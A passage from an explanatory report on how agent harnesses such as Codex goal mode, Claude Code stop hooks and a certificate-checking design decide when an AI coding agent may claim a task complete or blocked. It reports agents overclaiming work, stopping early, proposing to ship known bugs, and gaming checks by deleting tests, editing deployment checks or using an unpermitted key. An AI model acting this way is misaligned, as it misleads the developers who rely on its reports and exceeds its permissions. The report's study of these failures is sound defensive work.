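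Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the events rose from zero before 8 March to an average of ten a day through the end of the month. This is evidence of a change only if the script was already running before 8 March, or if someone searched the earlier sessions for the same phrases. The counts are also reported without the total number of turns, so ten events a day could be a large or a small share, and the number would rise if the team gave the agent more work.

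When StanAngeloff posted the issue *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* on Hacker News, he called it plausible but also AI-generated. He said he had needed to give Claude Code more and more written instructions since about mid-March. His experience supports the complaint that something had changed, but it doesn't confirm any particular count.

None of the five categories covers an agent that reports being blocked by an obstacle it could have overcome. For example, "I cannot deploy without a credential" contains none of the example phrases, whether the credential is missing or is in a file the agent never opened. The log therefore provides almost no evidence about false blocks, the error that a minimum number of attempts is meant to prevent.

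### Why agents stop early

Reduced effort is the best-documented explanation for the wider decline that Claude Code users reported that spring. Fortune (2026) connected the complaints to a lower default "effort" level, a setting that limits how many tokens the model uses on a request. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three separate changes, which the company said it had resolved by 20 April. Tessl (2026), a vendor's blog, summarizes the causes as prompt changes, caching bugs and adjustments to how the system handled reasoning. Anthropic also said that direct access to its models through the API was unaffected, which suggests that the problem was in the product around the model.

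Some of Laurenzo's other figures fit this explanation and do not depend on matching phrases. According to Knowledge Space, the number of files Claude Code read per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, and the share of edits without first reading the file rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. An agent that puts less effort into each request would plausibly read less before editing. It might also stop sooner, but neither the figures nor Anthropic's explanation isolates early stopping. Running the same tasks at two effort levels and counting the premature stops would directly test whether lower effort makes the agent stop early.

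A length penalty during training could have a similar effect, since a model that scores better for short answers may learn to end its work early. This is conjecture for the runs described here. A commenter on Hacker News similarly guesses that flat monthly subscriptions give companies a reason to build harnesses that use fewer tokens. The incentive is real, but it is not evidence that any company made its agent stop early to save money.

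Training on short tasks and conversations would explain why the agent wrote a hypothesis and waited. In a conversation, a complete answer to one part of a question is a natural place to stop. Fei and colleagues interpret the forecasting run this way, saying the agent mistook an unattended run for an interactive chat. The link to training is still conjecture, because they compared finished models and did not vary the training. A general inability to keep going cannot be the cause, because the average run took 92 steps.

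There is less evidence that agents stop early out of concern about a filling context window. Only four of the 149 categorized events in Laurenzo's log mention session length, and the agent that stopped after 65 seconds could hardly have filled its window. But an agent's stated reason is weak evidence of the cause, and a long context could also lead it to write "good stopping point". Knowledge Space proposes another mechanism, in which a harness condenses a long conversation to make room and the summary keeps the state of the task but drops the instructions on how to work. This could make an agent more likely to quit late in a session, but the guide does not measure the effect.

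Caution about scope best fits the largest group in the log, ownership dodging and known-limitation labelling, which together account for 87 of the 149 categorized events (58%). Knowledge Space's guide attributes them partly to literal instruction-following and quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that Claude Opus 4.7 "tends to do exactly what you asked". An agent that takes "repair the test" literally will leave a neighbouring bug alone unless asked to fix it. Users often want this, and training it away entirely would produce agents that make changes nobody requested. The guide also conjectures that developers overcorrected when they trained models to be less eager to please.

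The O'Reilly case is harder to explain by literal reading. The developer had explicitly told the model to fix everything on the list, and the model had the findings available, but it still proposed to ship with known bugs. It admitted that it was deferring work again, but the admission is not good evidence of why it did so, because a model can produce a fluent account of its earlier behaviour without access to the cause.

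## What a harness requires before it accepts "complete"

An agent can claim too much or stop too soon, but the harness determines whether its report ends the run. The harness can have the working model audit itself, have a second model review the claim, run a test, or require evidence that a program can check. These designs differ in who or what judges the claim, what information the judge has, and what happens if the claim is rejected.

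### Self-audit in Codex

Codex's goal mode began as an experiment, and according to gihyo.jp (2026) OpenAI made it generally available on 21 May 2026. The user writes a goal as a sentence, such as "make every check on this pull request pass". OpenAI's *Prompting* says this text is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. If the sentence is vague, the agent has only a vague standard for judging its own work.

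The harness stores the objective in a database, along with the goal's status, its token budget, and the tokens and time used so far. According to a reading of the source code posted in May 2026 on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, this preserves the objective when Codex compresses a long conversation into a summary, which may lose details. The harness rereads the objective from the database for every continuation turn.

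When a turn ends, the harness starts a continuation turn only if the goal is active, no other turn is running, and no user message is waiting, so new instructions take precedence over the loop. Codex must also not be in Plan mode, where it proposes work without carrying it out. Just before starting the turn, the harness rereads the database in case the user has paused or replaced the goal.

According to OpenAI's guide, if a continuation turn makes no tool call, Codex suppresses the next automatic continuation. This keeps the model from using up its budget on messages to itself. CSDN found the rule in a source code comment but found no separate field that obviously implements it, so the May version may not have enforced the rule exactly as the guide describes.

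The harness and the user control most of a goal's six statuses. The model can set an existing goal only to "complete" or "blocked". *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, another reading of the source code, by 60ke, also reports this.

| Status | Who sets it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The user, or the model at the user's explicit request | The harness may start continuation turns |
| Paused | The user | The goal waits until the user resumes it |
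| Complete | The model, after a completion audit | The loop ends |
| Blocked | The model, after the same obstacle has recurred for three turns | The loop stops until the user resumes the goal |
| Budget-limited | The harness, when the goal has used its token budget | The model summarizes its progress and stops |
| Usage-limited | The harness, at a usage limit | Substantive work stops |

The budget counts the tokens the model writes and the input it processes, except cached input, which is text the servers have kept from an earlier request. If the last check passes on the tool call that uses up the budget, the model may still mark the goal complete.

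In each continuation turn, the same agent receives a hidden message with the objective, the remaining budget and instructions for a completion audit. The agent must treat completion as unproven at the start. It derives concrete requirements from the objective and from any files or specifications the objective mentions. For each requirement, it names the evidence that would prove completion and inspects the current state. It then decides whether the evidence proves completion, contradicts it, shows unfinished work, is too weak, or is missing. The agent may mark the goal complete only if every requirement is proven.

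In the pull-request example, the agent would have to check the current status of both the test suite and the trial deployment. A successful run of the flaky test alone would not be enough, because the instructions forbid using "a narrow check to support a broad claim". They also tell the model to count passing tests as evidence only after confirming that the tests cover the requirement. An agent that followed these instructions would notice that no test for the export function contains an accented name, and would try exporting "Zoë".

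If the audit fails, the model leaves the goal active and keeps working. Under its instructions, the model must not shrink the objective to what it can finish in one turn, for example by fixing one test and presenting that as the whole job.

All of this depends on the model following a prompt. The tool that marks a goal complete has only a status field, so the tool call doesn't show the harness whether the model checked every requirement or skipped the audit. A model that overclaims in a report, as many did in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, could also overclaim in an audit.

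An audit done in good faith can also pass unfinished work, because the model that did the work also interprets the goal. Suppose the agent read in an old document that the deployment check is optional. It may skip the check and then omit it from the list of requirements, so the audit passes. OpenAI writes that Codex stops when it is "confident" it has reached the stopping condition, and suggests treating a goal as a background task that needs no monitoring. That is reasonable for a low-stakes, reversible job. But OpenAI's guide gives no rates of false success with and without the audit, so there is little basis for relying on the audit when a mistake would be serious.

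The wording of a goal can make it easier for an agent to report completion honestly. In OpenAI's guide, the task is to reproduce a paper about hedging financial risk with neural networks. The paper does not include the random seeds, training data paths or saved models, so nobody could replay the original experiments exactly. The goal therefore asked Codex to attempt every headline result and deliver a report that separates reproduced mechanics, approximate results, blocked claims and remaining uncertainty. Codex could truthfully say it had completed this goal, whereas if the goal had been "reproduce the paper", it would have had to leave the task unfinished or exaggerate.

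Codex keeps no stored list of subtasks. According to CSDN, the model breaks the objective down again as it works, so an early mistake in the breakdown doesn't become permanent. But Codex also has no lasting record of which parts are done. In Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, an initializer agent instead runs once at the start and writes a comprehensive file of required features, partly to keep later sessions from considering the project complete too early. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, the file for a copy of the claude.ai website held over 200 features with detailed test steps, each initially marked `passes: false`.

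With such a file, an agent in a fresh session can't easily mistake a half-built website for a finished one. But if the agent marks its own features as passed, the list can still contain false claims about individual features.

### Easy ways to satisfy a goal

An audit also fails if the goal allows a result the user didn't want. For example, an agent can make "all checks pass" true by deleting a flaky test. The security firm Trail of Bits had this problem when it used Codex to look for bugs in heavily reviewed open-source software, including Rust, curl and zlib. It described its remedy in *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* in July 2026.

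The firm's engineers have Codex write the goal. They then ask it to find ways a model could satisfy that goal without doing the intended work, and to revise the criteria before the run starts. For the pull request, Codex might add a rule that the agent may not delete, skip or weaken a test. The engineers repeat this review as they discover new shortcuts, which suggests that a single review does not find them all.

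They also built aicov, a tool that tracks which lines of code Codex has read. Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when the engineers explicitly asked it to read everything. A record like this would expose most of the overclaims that Smyth and colleagues found, since it shows which files the agent never opened, whatever the agent claims. It can't show whether the agent understood what it read.

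Finding no bugs doesn't prove that there are none. Trail of Bits treats "no bugs found" as an intermediate result and tells the agent in its goal to persist. This could push the agent to present harmless oddities as bugs, because only a finding lets it finish. In the firm's pipeline for the Rust compiler, two judges using different models therefore examine each candidate. One checks whether the security risk is genuine, and the other focuses on a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the bug is real. Both must accept a candidate for it to count as validated, and it is then checked for duplicates before anyone reports it.

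The goal's scope also affected what the agents found. When the engineers gave Codex the exact cause of a known bug and asked for variants, it found none. A one-sentence description of the type of bug led to many discoveries, and the engineers reported nine of them. The prompt "find bugs in [X]" was too broad, and the run continued without any way to tell when it was done.

In the audit of zlib, Codex kept returning to the same part of the code. The engineers added coverage requirements to the goal, but Codex then put coverage ahead of finding bugs. They got much better results by assigning individual parts of the code to separate sessions and using an open-ended session for the rest. If a goal combines requirements that are easy and hard to measure, the agent may focus on the easily measured ones and still report a long list of satisfied requirements.

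These lessons come from a project that Trail of Bits runs jointly with OpenAI. The firm did not run the same searches with and without each technique, so it is unclear how much the goal review or aicov helped it find bugs.

### A second model as evaluator

In Claude Code's /goal, a separate evaluator, which is a small, fast model, decides whether the goal has been met and gives a short reason. If the goal has not yet been met, the working model uses that reason as guidance for its next turn. For the pull request, the reason might be that the test suite passes but the deployment check still fails.

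The evaluator checks whether the condition is met even if the agent has not claimed to be finished. This helps with an agent like InternVL, which often reached its goal in the simulated house and kept moving without reporting that it was done. In Codex, the working model itself has to determine that it is done.

The timing of the check matters if work continues in the background, as it did when an agent in Fei and colleagues' study ended its turn while training was still running. According to Anthropic's documentation for /goal, Claude Code does not evaluate a turn that ends while a background command or subagent is still running. When the work finishes, Claude Code delivers the result as a new turn. If the goal has waited 30 minutes, a check-in becomes due, in which Claude Code asks the agent to read the output of the running tasks and fix or stop any that are stuck. While the session is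 idle, Claude Code starts at most three check-ins before the user has to send another prompt.

The evaluator can't call tools to open a file or rerun a test, so it judges only what the agent has brought into the conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as "`npm test` exits 0" (`npm test` is a common command for running a JavaScript project's tests). It also suggests constraints such as "no other test file is modified", which would rule out some of the shortcuts that Trail of Bits looks for.

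A carefully written condition doesn't make the evaluator reliable. If the agent runs the tests in one folder and writes that all tests pass, the evaluator has to detect that the output covers only that folder. Confident wording of this kind swayed Advani's judges. A judge from the same family as the working model may also miss some of the same errors. Users can choose a stronger model for the evaluation, but Anthropic's page gives no error rate for either the small model or a stronger one.

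In LangChain's Deep Agents Code, the user reviews the acceptance criteria before work begins. As LangChain's *Goals and rubrics* describes, the user enters an objective, such as "add OAuth refresh handling", and the agent drafts the criteria. The user can then accept them, edit them, ask for a revision or cancel. This review can expose a misunderstanding about the objective before the agent writes any code.

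The harness then has a grader check each follow-up turn against the accepted criteria. Under LangChain's *update_goal*, the goal completes automatically once a grading turn finds the criteria satisfied. The agent can call the tool with the status "complete", but this only gives the grader evidence for the claim. The call must include a written note, which Codex's equivalent does not require. The agent can report itself blocked without waiting for the grader to find the criteria satisfied.

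Users can choose which model does the grading and limit how often it grades. The underlying loop ends with one of three verdicts, which LangChain calls satisfied, failed and max_iterations_reached. A run that hits the limit therefore gets a different label from one that met its criteria. In Claude Code, these two outcomes can be confused when "or stop after 20 turns" is part of the condition.

LangChain describes the loop as an agent that evaluates itself and iterates. The grader's independence depends on the model the user assigns to it, and possibly on what else the grader sees. The criteria can also be too narrow. If a user skims the draft criteria and accepts "tests pass", garbled names will go unnoticed. Nobody can review draft criteria in runs without a user present, so LangChain has users supply the criteria in advance.

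Anthropic has also built a harness in which a planner, a generator and an evaluator divide the work, and reports that the harness produced complete web applications in autonomous sessions lasting several hours. According to ericfode in *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, the evaluator is separate because agents grade their own work too generously, especially in subjective matters such as visual design. But the harness also added planning and structured handovers between sessions, so its results can't show how much completion claims improve when a second model judges them.

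The value of such a component may also change with the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks early when it sensed that it was nearing its context limit. Anthropic added context resets to the harness in response, and warns that assumptions about a model's limitations become outdated as models improve. An evaluator that prevented many false successes last year could now mostly add delay, so it is worth retesting with each new model.

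### Tests as a gate

A harness can also let a program decide whether the agent may stop. In Claude Code, a developer can write a stop hook that runs the test suite whenever the agent is about to stop. If the tests pass, the script ends with exit code 0 and the agent may stop. If they fail, the script ends with exit code 2, and Claude Code sends the script's error message to the model as the reason to continue. The script checks the files, so the agent's confident wording doesn't affect the result.

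The exit code is easy to get wrong. Test programs commonly signal failure with exit code 1, but according to Anthropic's guide to hooks, Claude Code treats most codes other than 0 and 2 as an error in the hook and, for most events, lets the action go ahead. A developer who registers the bare test command would probably get a gate that never blocks anything. Anthropic's example runs `npm test` inside a short script that turns any failure into exit code 2.

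After stop hooks have made the agent continue eight times in a row, Claude Code overrides the next block and ends the turn with a warning. This keeps a check that never passes from trapping the agent. The tests may still be failing at that point, so the end of a turn doesn't prove that the checks passed.

The counter resets whenever the agent calls a tool. This makes sense for an agent that is still repairing code, because a hard bug may take more than eight attempts. But like the safeguard against goal turns without tool use, the cap doesn't stop an agent that keeps rerunning the deployment without the credential.

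As another safeguard, Claude Code passes the hook a field called `stop_hook_active`, which is true if the agent is already continuing because of an earlier refusal. Anthropic recommends in its guide that the script exit early when this field is true. A test gate written that way refuses only once, because the next time the agent tries to stop, the script exits before running any tests. A strict gate has to rerun the tests each time and rely on the cap or some other rule for recognizing a hopeless case.

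Codex has moved in the other direction. Its first stop hooks could keep the agent from finishing only once in a row, but a later change, *stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics*, lets them keep it going forever. This gives hook developers more control, but they have to prevent endless loops themselves.

Even a well-written stop hook can't easily distinguish a claim of completion from a question, because it runs whenever Claude finishes responding. A hook that requires passing tests will therefore also block an agent that stops to ask whether it may run a database migration. A gate on the TaskCompleted event works better because it runs when an agent marks an item on its task list as completed. It also runs when an agent on a team ends its turn with items still in progress. In Anthropic's example, the item stays open if tests fail.

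A flaky test also makes a test gate unreliable. If the test passes half the time, regardless of the code, and the agent tries to stop three times, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Repeated refusals therefore weaken the gate, since each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Requiring five passes in a row would reduce the chance for a single attempt to about 3%, but the test would have to run more often.

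Even stable tests can let faulty work through if they check less than the requirement. The gate opens for the export function that garbles "Zoë", and it also opens if the agent has deleted the failing test. Anthropic's guide shows how to block edits to protected files, which a developer could set to include the tests. However, the guide warns that agents can also change files through shell commands, which a hook on the editing tools does not catch.

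Claude Code's agent-based hooks start a subagent that can read files, search the code and use other tools for up to 50 turns before deciding whether the agent may stop. The subagent could notice the missing test for accented names, which the test script and an evaluator that sees only the conversation would probably miss. Anthropic still labels these hooks experimental and recommends ordinary scripts for production work. The hooks also lack the "impossible" verdict, so a subagent that notices the missing credential can only allow the stop or send the agent back to work.

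### Evidence attached to the claim

A harness can instead require the agent to prove its claim in a form a program can check. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) calls this evidence-carrying termination. Before the run, someone writes a contract that lists the values the answer must contain, the entities and dates those values must refer to, and the calculations the agent may use. During the run, the harness records each tool result as a receipt, with its source, its scope and whether the call succeeded.

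To finish, the agent submits a certificate that gives each required value, the receipts it comes from and the calculation that connects them. A program then checks that the certificate belongs to this task and this set of receipts, and that no required value is missing. It also checks that every cited receipt exists, comes from a successful call and covers the right entity and dates. Finally, it repeats each calculation and compares the result with the stated value. If any check fails, the program returns "continue" with a code for the reason.

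For the pull request, the contract could require the status of each check on the latest version of the code. If the agent cited a passing test result from before its last edit, the program would reject the claim because the receipt, though genuine, would be for an older version.

#### The frozen snapshots

Liu tested the design on synthetic data questions, such as looking up a value, ranking the largest groups, comparing two dates, or recognizing that data is missing. Liu admitted a task only if two independent programs agreed on the answer. For each of 36 tasks held back from development, Liu prepared a correct finished state and eight faulty versions, with errors such as a missing required value, a number altered after retrieval, or a reference to a receipt that did not exist.

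The certificate check accepted all 36 correct states and none of the 288 faulty ones, and it never wrongly declared the agent stuck. Liu mainly compared it with a "critic", a program from an existing codebase that decides when an agent may stop. The critic accepted 252 faulty states and declared the agent stuck in the other 36, although the agent could still have recovered. A language model that read the full record accepted 56 faulty states, rejected 18 of the 36 correct ones, and wrongly declared the agent stuck 15 times.

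The difference between 0 and 252 mainly confirms that the certificate check works as designed, because Liu planted faults that match the requirements it enforces. The critic also decided every snapshot through built-in shortcuts, without using a language model. When Liu switched off individual checks, removing the one for missing values let through 36 faulty states, as did removing the repeated calculation. Removing the check for successful calls let through none, because other checks caught those cases.

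An "unsafe" completion in this study also differs from a false success. Liu's reference policy had access to the right answers and still accepted 144 of the faulty states. Presumably the answer in those states was correct but the evidence for it was not. A completion claim in such a state resembles that of the agent whose untested export function happens to work.

#### The live runs

Liu then let agents continue from a given state on 24 new tasks. Each task had a clean starting state, where the agent already had everything it needed to finish, and a recoverably incomplete one, where something was missing or wrong but the agent could still fix it. Each agent could make up to four decisions and three further tool calls. Liu ran each task from both states under four stopping rules, three times each, for a total of 576 runs.

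The main analysis leaves out two tasks that tested what happens when the receipts are unreliable. The remaining 22 tasks give 66 runs per stopping rule from each starting point. The controller in the table is the program that normally surrounds the critic, and it tries once to recover when the critic declares the agent stuck.

| Stopping rule | Premature unsupported stops (of 66 incomplete starts) | Successful recoveries (of 66) | Clean runs wrongly continued (of 66) | Supported completions (of 132) | Average decision turns |
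|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 47 | 3 | 0 | 84 | 1.02 |
| Critic with controller | 40 | 12 | 0 | 92 | 1.09 |
| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 19 | 21 | 64 | 2.34 |
| Certificate check | 0 | 18 | 0 | 97 | 1.99 |

With the controller, 40 of the 66 runs from incomplete states (61%) ended prematurely without support, compared with none with the certificate check. Resampling the tasks gives a 95% interval of 41 to 79 percentage points for the difference. This result is more informative than the snapshots because the agents could react to a refusal. Liu also included three kinds of fault absent from the first study. On those faults, the certificate check had no premature stops in 18 runs, compared with 6 for the controller.

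The certificate check had a much smaller effect on the amount of finished work. Supported completions rose from 92 to 97 of 132, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0 to 9 percentage points. Liu set out to show only that completions would not fall by more than 10 percentage points, and the result clearly meets that standard.

If all 66 clean runs ended in a supported completion, as the absence of wrong continuations suggests, then 31 of the runs from incomplete states did too. The other 35 ended without an accepted claim. The controller would have had 26 supported completions and 40 unsupported stops. By this estimate, the certificate check turned most of the false endings into unfinished runs and only a few into finished work. This still helps a user who would otherwise have relied on a false report.

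A sceptical judge can block valid completions. The language model reading the full record allowed fewer than half as many unsupported stops as the controller, but it also sent back 21 of the 66 runs that were ready to finish and had the fewest supported completions of all. Liu used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, for the model calls, so a current evaluator may well do better. Liu reports wrong "stuck" decisions only for the snapshots, so we don't know how often each rule gave up on a recoverable task in the live runs.

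On average, the certificate check used 0.90 more decision turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.34 more seconds per run than the controller. The estimated extra cost was about a quarter of a cent. These figures leave out the work of writing the contract, which could easily be the largest expense for a task that is run only once.

The guarantee also depends on a complete contract and accurate receipts. If the contract omits a requirement, the agent can satisfy every check and still leave the task undone. If the software that records the receipts fabricates one, the program cannot detect it, and Liu says that the certificate does not establish external truth. No independent group has yet reported reproducing the results, which come from one model setup and six forms of synthetic question.

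A contract for "make every check pass" would be fairly easy to write, because a program can read each check's name and status. For an export function that must handle accented names, someone would have to decide which names to include and what the correct output is, much as they would when writing a test. If the request is to make a module easier to maintain, the harness has no value to recompute, so it would still need a person or a model to judge the result.

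## What counts as being blocked

A harness that lets an agent stop with a blocked report needs a separate standard for judging that report, because a test suite can show that a task is unfinished but not whether the agent could still finish it.

### Four conditions

Suppose the trial deployment in the pull-request example has just failed because the script found no credential. The agent is blocked only if four conditions hold.

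An agent must have identified the blocker before it reports that it is blocked. A person can act on "The script needs a key called DEPLOY_TOKEN, and the environment has none", but "The deployment fails" only describes a symptom that could have many causes.

An agent is blocked only if it has no useful work left on any other part of the task. If a deployment is waiting for a developer to add a key while a flaky test is failing, the agent is not yet blocked, because it can repair the test in the meantime. If it reports itself blocked now, the developer will add the key and later find that the test still fails.

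An agent is blocked only if it also has no permitted way around the blocker. It can still be blocked if it finds a colleague's key in an old log, or could edit the deployment check so that it always passes. Nobody gave the agent permission to use the key, and editing the check would leave the deployment undone.

Finally, an agent is blocked only if the user or the outside world can remove the obstacle. Otherwise the task is impossible. For example, no program can shrink every possible file without losing information. The agent should report an impossible task too, but it should ask the user for a different goal, since no credential or repaired server would help.

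The table compares these conditions with the instructions for Codex, which CSDN reproduces, and with LangChain's reference for Deep Agents Code.

| Condition | Codex | Deep Agents Code |
|---|---|---|
| Identified blocker | Implied: "the same blocking condition" must recur, but the tool call has no field for naming it | Stated: the agent must write a note with "the specific blocker" |
| No useful work left elsewhere | Stated: the agent "cannot make meaningful progress" | Unclear: "cannot proceed" could refer to one step or to the whole goal |
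| No permitted route around it | Implied by "truly at an impasse" | Implied by "cannot proceed" |
| A change that only others can supply | Stated: "user input or an external-state change" | Partly stated: user input only |

Codex also requires the same blocker to recur for three turns, while LangChain sets no minimum. The definitions differ most for an outage, such as when a package server is down. The agent needs nothing from the user in that case, so LangChain's definition, read literally, does not let it report a block. Codex's definition covers the outage because the server's recovery is an external change.

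Neither definition mentions permission. An agent that takes "cannot" to mean "is unable to" might treat the colleague's key as a way to make progress, unless another instruction forbids using it.

Codex's definition has spread to at least one other harness, the agent framework Bamboo, whose tool for ending a goal is described as a mirror of Codex's. Bamboo adds a separate evaluator that checks the agent's claim before the run stops and can catch a false claim of being blocked.

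### What Codex excludes

Codex's instructions forbid a blocked report "merely because the work is hard, slow, uncertain, incomplete, or would benefit from clarification". In these situations the agent can usually keep working or wait for a result. If its fix for a hard bug fails, it can investigate further, and if a build is slow, it can wait for the build to finish. If a requirement is unclear, the agent can often make a reasonable assumption and tell the user about it.

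The word "merely" allows for cases where the difficulty comes with a real blocker. A bug may be hard to fix because it occurs only on a machine the agent can't reach. In that case, the agent should report the lack of access.

*Codex CLI /goal Workflows* (2026), a practitioner's guide, defines "blocked" more loosely. Its examples are missing credentials, ambiguous requirements and "a failing test it cannot fix". Only missing credentials clearly count as blocked under Codex's exclusions. An agent can't easily tell whether it cannot fix a test or just hasn't fixed it yet. A user who relied on the guide might also expect the agent to ask about an ambiguous requirement, although Codex's instructions favour carrying on.

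Bamboo's tool description on docs.rs repeats Codex's exclusions except the one about clarification. This gives an agent slightly more room to stop and ask, but it still counts as blocked only if it can't make progress without outside help.

### Six cases

A missing credential, such as a deployment key, is the clearest case of a blocker. Rerunning the deployment will produce the same error until somebody adds the key. Looking for the key is more informative, because the script shows what name it should have and the setup instructions may say who issues it. The agent is blocked once it has looked everywhere it is allowed to without finding the key and has finished all the work that doesn't need it.

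Retrying when a service is down provides new information, because the service may have recovered. Ten requests within a second add little, though, since they mostly test the same moment. Codex's server documentation, *app server*, recommends exponential backoff with jitter for programs that receive the message "Server overloaded; retry later." They wait longer after each failure and vary the delays slightly so that clients don't all return at once. An agent whose package server is down could do the same and work on something else between attempts. It should report a block if the outage outlasts any reasonable wait, or immediately if it learns that the operator has shut the service down permanently.

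Rereading an ambiguous requirement rarely helps, but other sources might. If a developer asks for an export with dates "in the usual format", the agent can look at existing exports and tests, choose the format they use, and mention the choice in its report. A wrong guess would take a minute to correct. If the instruction is to delete inactive accounts and nothing defines "inactive", a wrong guess could destroy data. The agent needs an answer before it deletes anything, and it is blocked once it has done the rest of the task. Codex does not count work as blocked because it "would benefit from clarification", which is sensible for the date format but dangerous if an agent applies it to the accounts.

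Contradictory requirements can block an agent before it has attempted anything. For example, one test may require a function to return zero for an empty order, while another requires the same call to raise an error. No code can pass both, and the agent can see this from the tests alone. It should confirm that both tests make the same call under the same settings, then ask the developer which one is right. Failing to meet two requirements at once does not show that they conflict. An agent that has failed to speed up a checkout page without breaking its tests may only be facing a difficult trade-off.

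When an agent is refused permission for one approach, asking again does not make that approach available unless the circumstances have changed. If the developer refuses a database migration, the agent may still be able to repair the flaky test without one. It is blocked only if every remaining approach needs permission that it lacks. OpenAI is testing a Persistent mode for Codex, in which the agent wakes itself up to check on its work. According to *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026), a reading of the source code, the instructions for this mode include "Persistence does not broaden that scope". Under this rule, a refusal still applies however many times the agent tries.

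An agent is not yet blocked when two fixes for a bug have failed, because it can still add logging, find the change that introduced the bug, or reduce the failure to a smaller example. Further attempts are informative if they test different explanations, but repeating a fix usually teaches the agent nothing. Flaky tests are a partial exception, because rerunning unchanged code shows how often the test fails, which the agent needs to know before it can tell whether a fix worked.

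### Why failed attempts are not a proof

To show that it is blocked, an agent has to rule out every permitted route. Each failed attempt rules out at most one, so two failed fixes may leave many others untried. A failed attempt may not even rule out the route it tested. In Fei and colleagues' study, for example, a research agent abandoned pretrained models after one hang, which its own leftover processes had caused.

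More failed attempts make it less likely that an easy solution remains, especially if the attempts were different. But the attempts may all rest on the same mistaken assumption. For example, an agent that edits the wrong file five times has learned very little about whether the bug is fixable.

Sometimes a single fact shows that no approach will work. In OpenAI's hedging example, Codex could not produce an exact replay, however many neural networks it trained, because the random seeds and saved models were missing. It could find this out before training anything by checking which materials were available. The missing materials blocked only the exact replay, so Codex went on to rebuild the pricing mechanics and train approximate replacements.

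Even this kind of proof depends on facts the agent may have wrong. The seeds might be posted elsewhere, or a credential might be stored under another name. Looking again is useful if it tests one of these possibilities. An agent can therefore make a better case for being blocked by naming the fact that rules out the remaining routes than by reporting how many times it has failed.

### Waiting for a build or deployment

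An agent that has started a twenty-minute build may have nothing to do until the build finishes, but it is waiting rather than blocked, because the build is already running and the agent doesn't need help. An agent that lacks a credential it needs is blocked, because it can't continue until someone provides one.

An agent that is waiting can become blocked. If a build that normally takes twenty minutes has been running for three hours, the agent should find out whether the build is stuck, and may have to ask someone to restart the build server. The agent can notice the delay only if it knows how much time has passed. *Time-Aware Agents* (2026) describes a setting in Codex 0.142 that gives the model the current time, so the agent can tell how long a check has taken and whether the wait has become unreasonable.

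None of Codex's six goal statuses fits an agent that is waiting. The goal isn't complete, and under the instructions work that is merely slow doesn't count as "blocked", so the goal stays active and the harness starts another turn. In issue 28144 on Codex's issue tracker, a user asks for a separate waiting status. The agent would give a reason and optionally a wake-up time, and Codex would make no model calls until a timer, the user or an outside event resumed the goal. The status would also survive a restart.

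OpenAI has added part of what the request describes. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.141.0-alpha.3* (2026) records a new sleep tool in a test release on 16 June. But a tool that pauses a run does less than a stored status from which Codex can resume when it receives an outside signal. In *Feature Request*, the user newlido asked for such signals on OpenAI's forum and was told only that the team would receive the idea for logging.

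*Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, by the software consultancy Relux Works, describes how agents waited in Codex 0.154 in September 2026. Goal mode started a new turn 0.03 seconds after the last one ended, and Codex gave the sleep tool by default only to GPT-6 Astra. Other models still had to poll, or repeatedly check whether the work had finished. In one session, an agent waiting for its helpers went through 173 continuation turns in 48 minutes, about one every 17 seconds, and reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens of conversation each turn. A notification would have let the agent end its turn and take one further step when the helpers were done.

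Relux Works also reports that 52 of its 3,808 sessions used goal mode, and that these accounted for half of all input tokens. Some of those tokens surely went into useful work, and the consultancy did not publish the logs, so this is weak evidence of how many tokens agents generally use while waiting. The single session shows more clearly how waiting uses up tokens.

The consultancy recommends a token budget for every goal, but this may give less protection than it seems to. At least in the May source code, the budget doesn't count cached input, which made up 97.8% of the input tokens in Relux Works' archive. An agent could therefore reread its conversation hundreds of times and use little of its budget.

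Persistent mode would handle waiting better. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* describes an agent that checks active work every one to three minutes, and less often when progress is slow. Before each sleep, it records the goal, recent status, completion criteria and next check time. Its instructions also tell it to prefer completion notifications where they exist. OpenAI has confirmed that it is experimenting with the mode but plans no launch soon, according to Infobae's *OpenAI prepara una IA capaz de trabajar durante horas o días* (2026), which relays reporting by Wired.

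As of Codex version 0.154, OpenAI had not added the requested separate waiting status. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* lists a later version, 0.169.1, which may handle waiting differently.

### What a blocked report should contain

OpenAI's guide recommends saying in the goal itself what Codex should report if it gets stuck. In the guide's example, if Codex can't run a benchmark or has no valid path left, it should list the routes it tried and the evidence it found, name the blocker, and say what input it needs next. For the missing credential, a good report might read:

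> I repaired the flaky test, and the test suite now passes on the latest commit. The staging deployment has not run because its script stops at the login step with the error "DEPLOY_TOKEN is not set". I checked the environment variables, the repository's configuration files and the setup guide. According to the guide, the platform team issues this token. Nothing else in the task is open. Could you add DEPLOY_TOKEN to the deployment settings, or run the deployment yourself and send me the log?

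A bad one might read:

> I tried several approaches, but the deployment keeps failing because of an authentication problem, so I am blocked. Could you check the configuration and tell me how you would like to proceed?

Both reports are true, but "an authentication problem" could mean a missing key, an expired key or an account without permission, and each needs a different fix. The developer also can't tell whether the flaky test still needs work. They would have to open the log and repeat the diagnosis before helping.

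The good report also makes a false block easy to correct. If the project recently renamed the key to STAGING_TOKEN, the developer can see that the agent looked for the old name and point this out. The bad report leaves out what the agent looked for, so the developer can't spot the mistake from it.

Deep Agents Code enforces a small part of this through its required note. In Codex, the details have to appear in the agent's message. A required note can still be inaccurate, because an agent that claims to have reviewed files it never opened could also falsely claim to have searched configuration files. The harness or the developer should therefore compare the routes the agent says it tried with the record of tool calls.

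## The three-turn rule in Codex

Codex restricts both what counts as being blocked and when an agent may report it. For example, an agent that can't find a deployment key must leave the goal open and meet the same obstacle in two more turns before it may change the goal's status.

### The text of the rule

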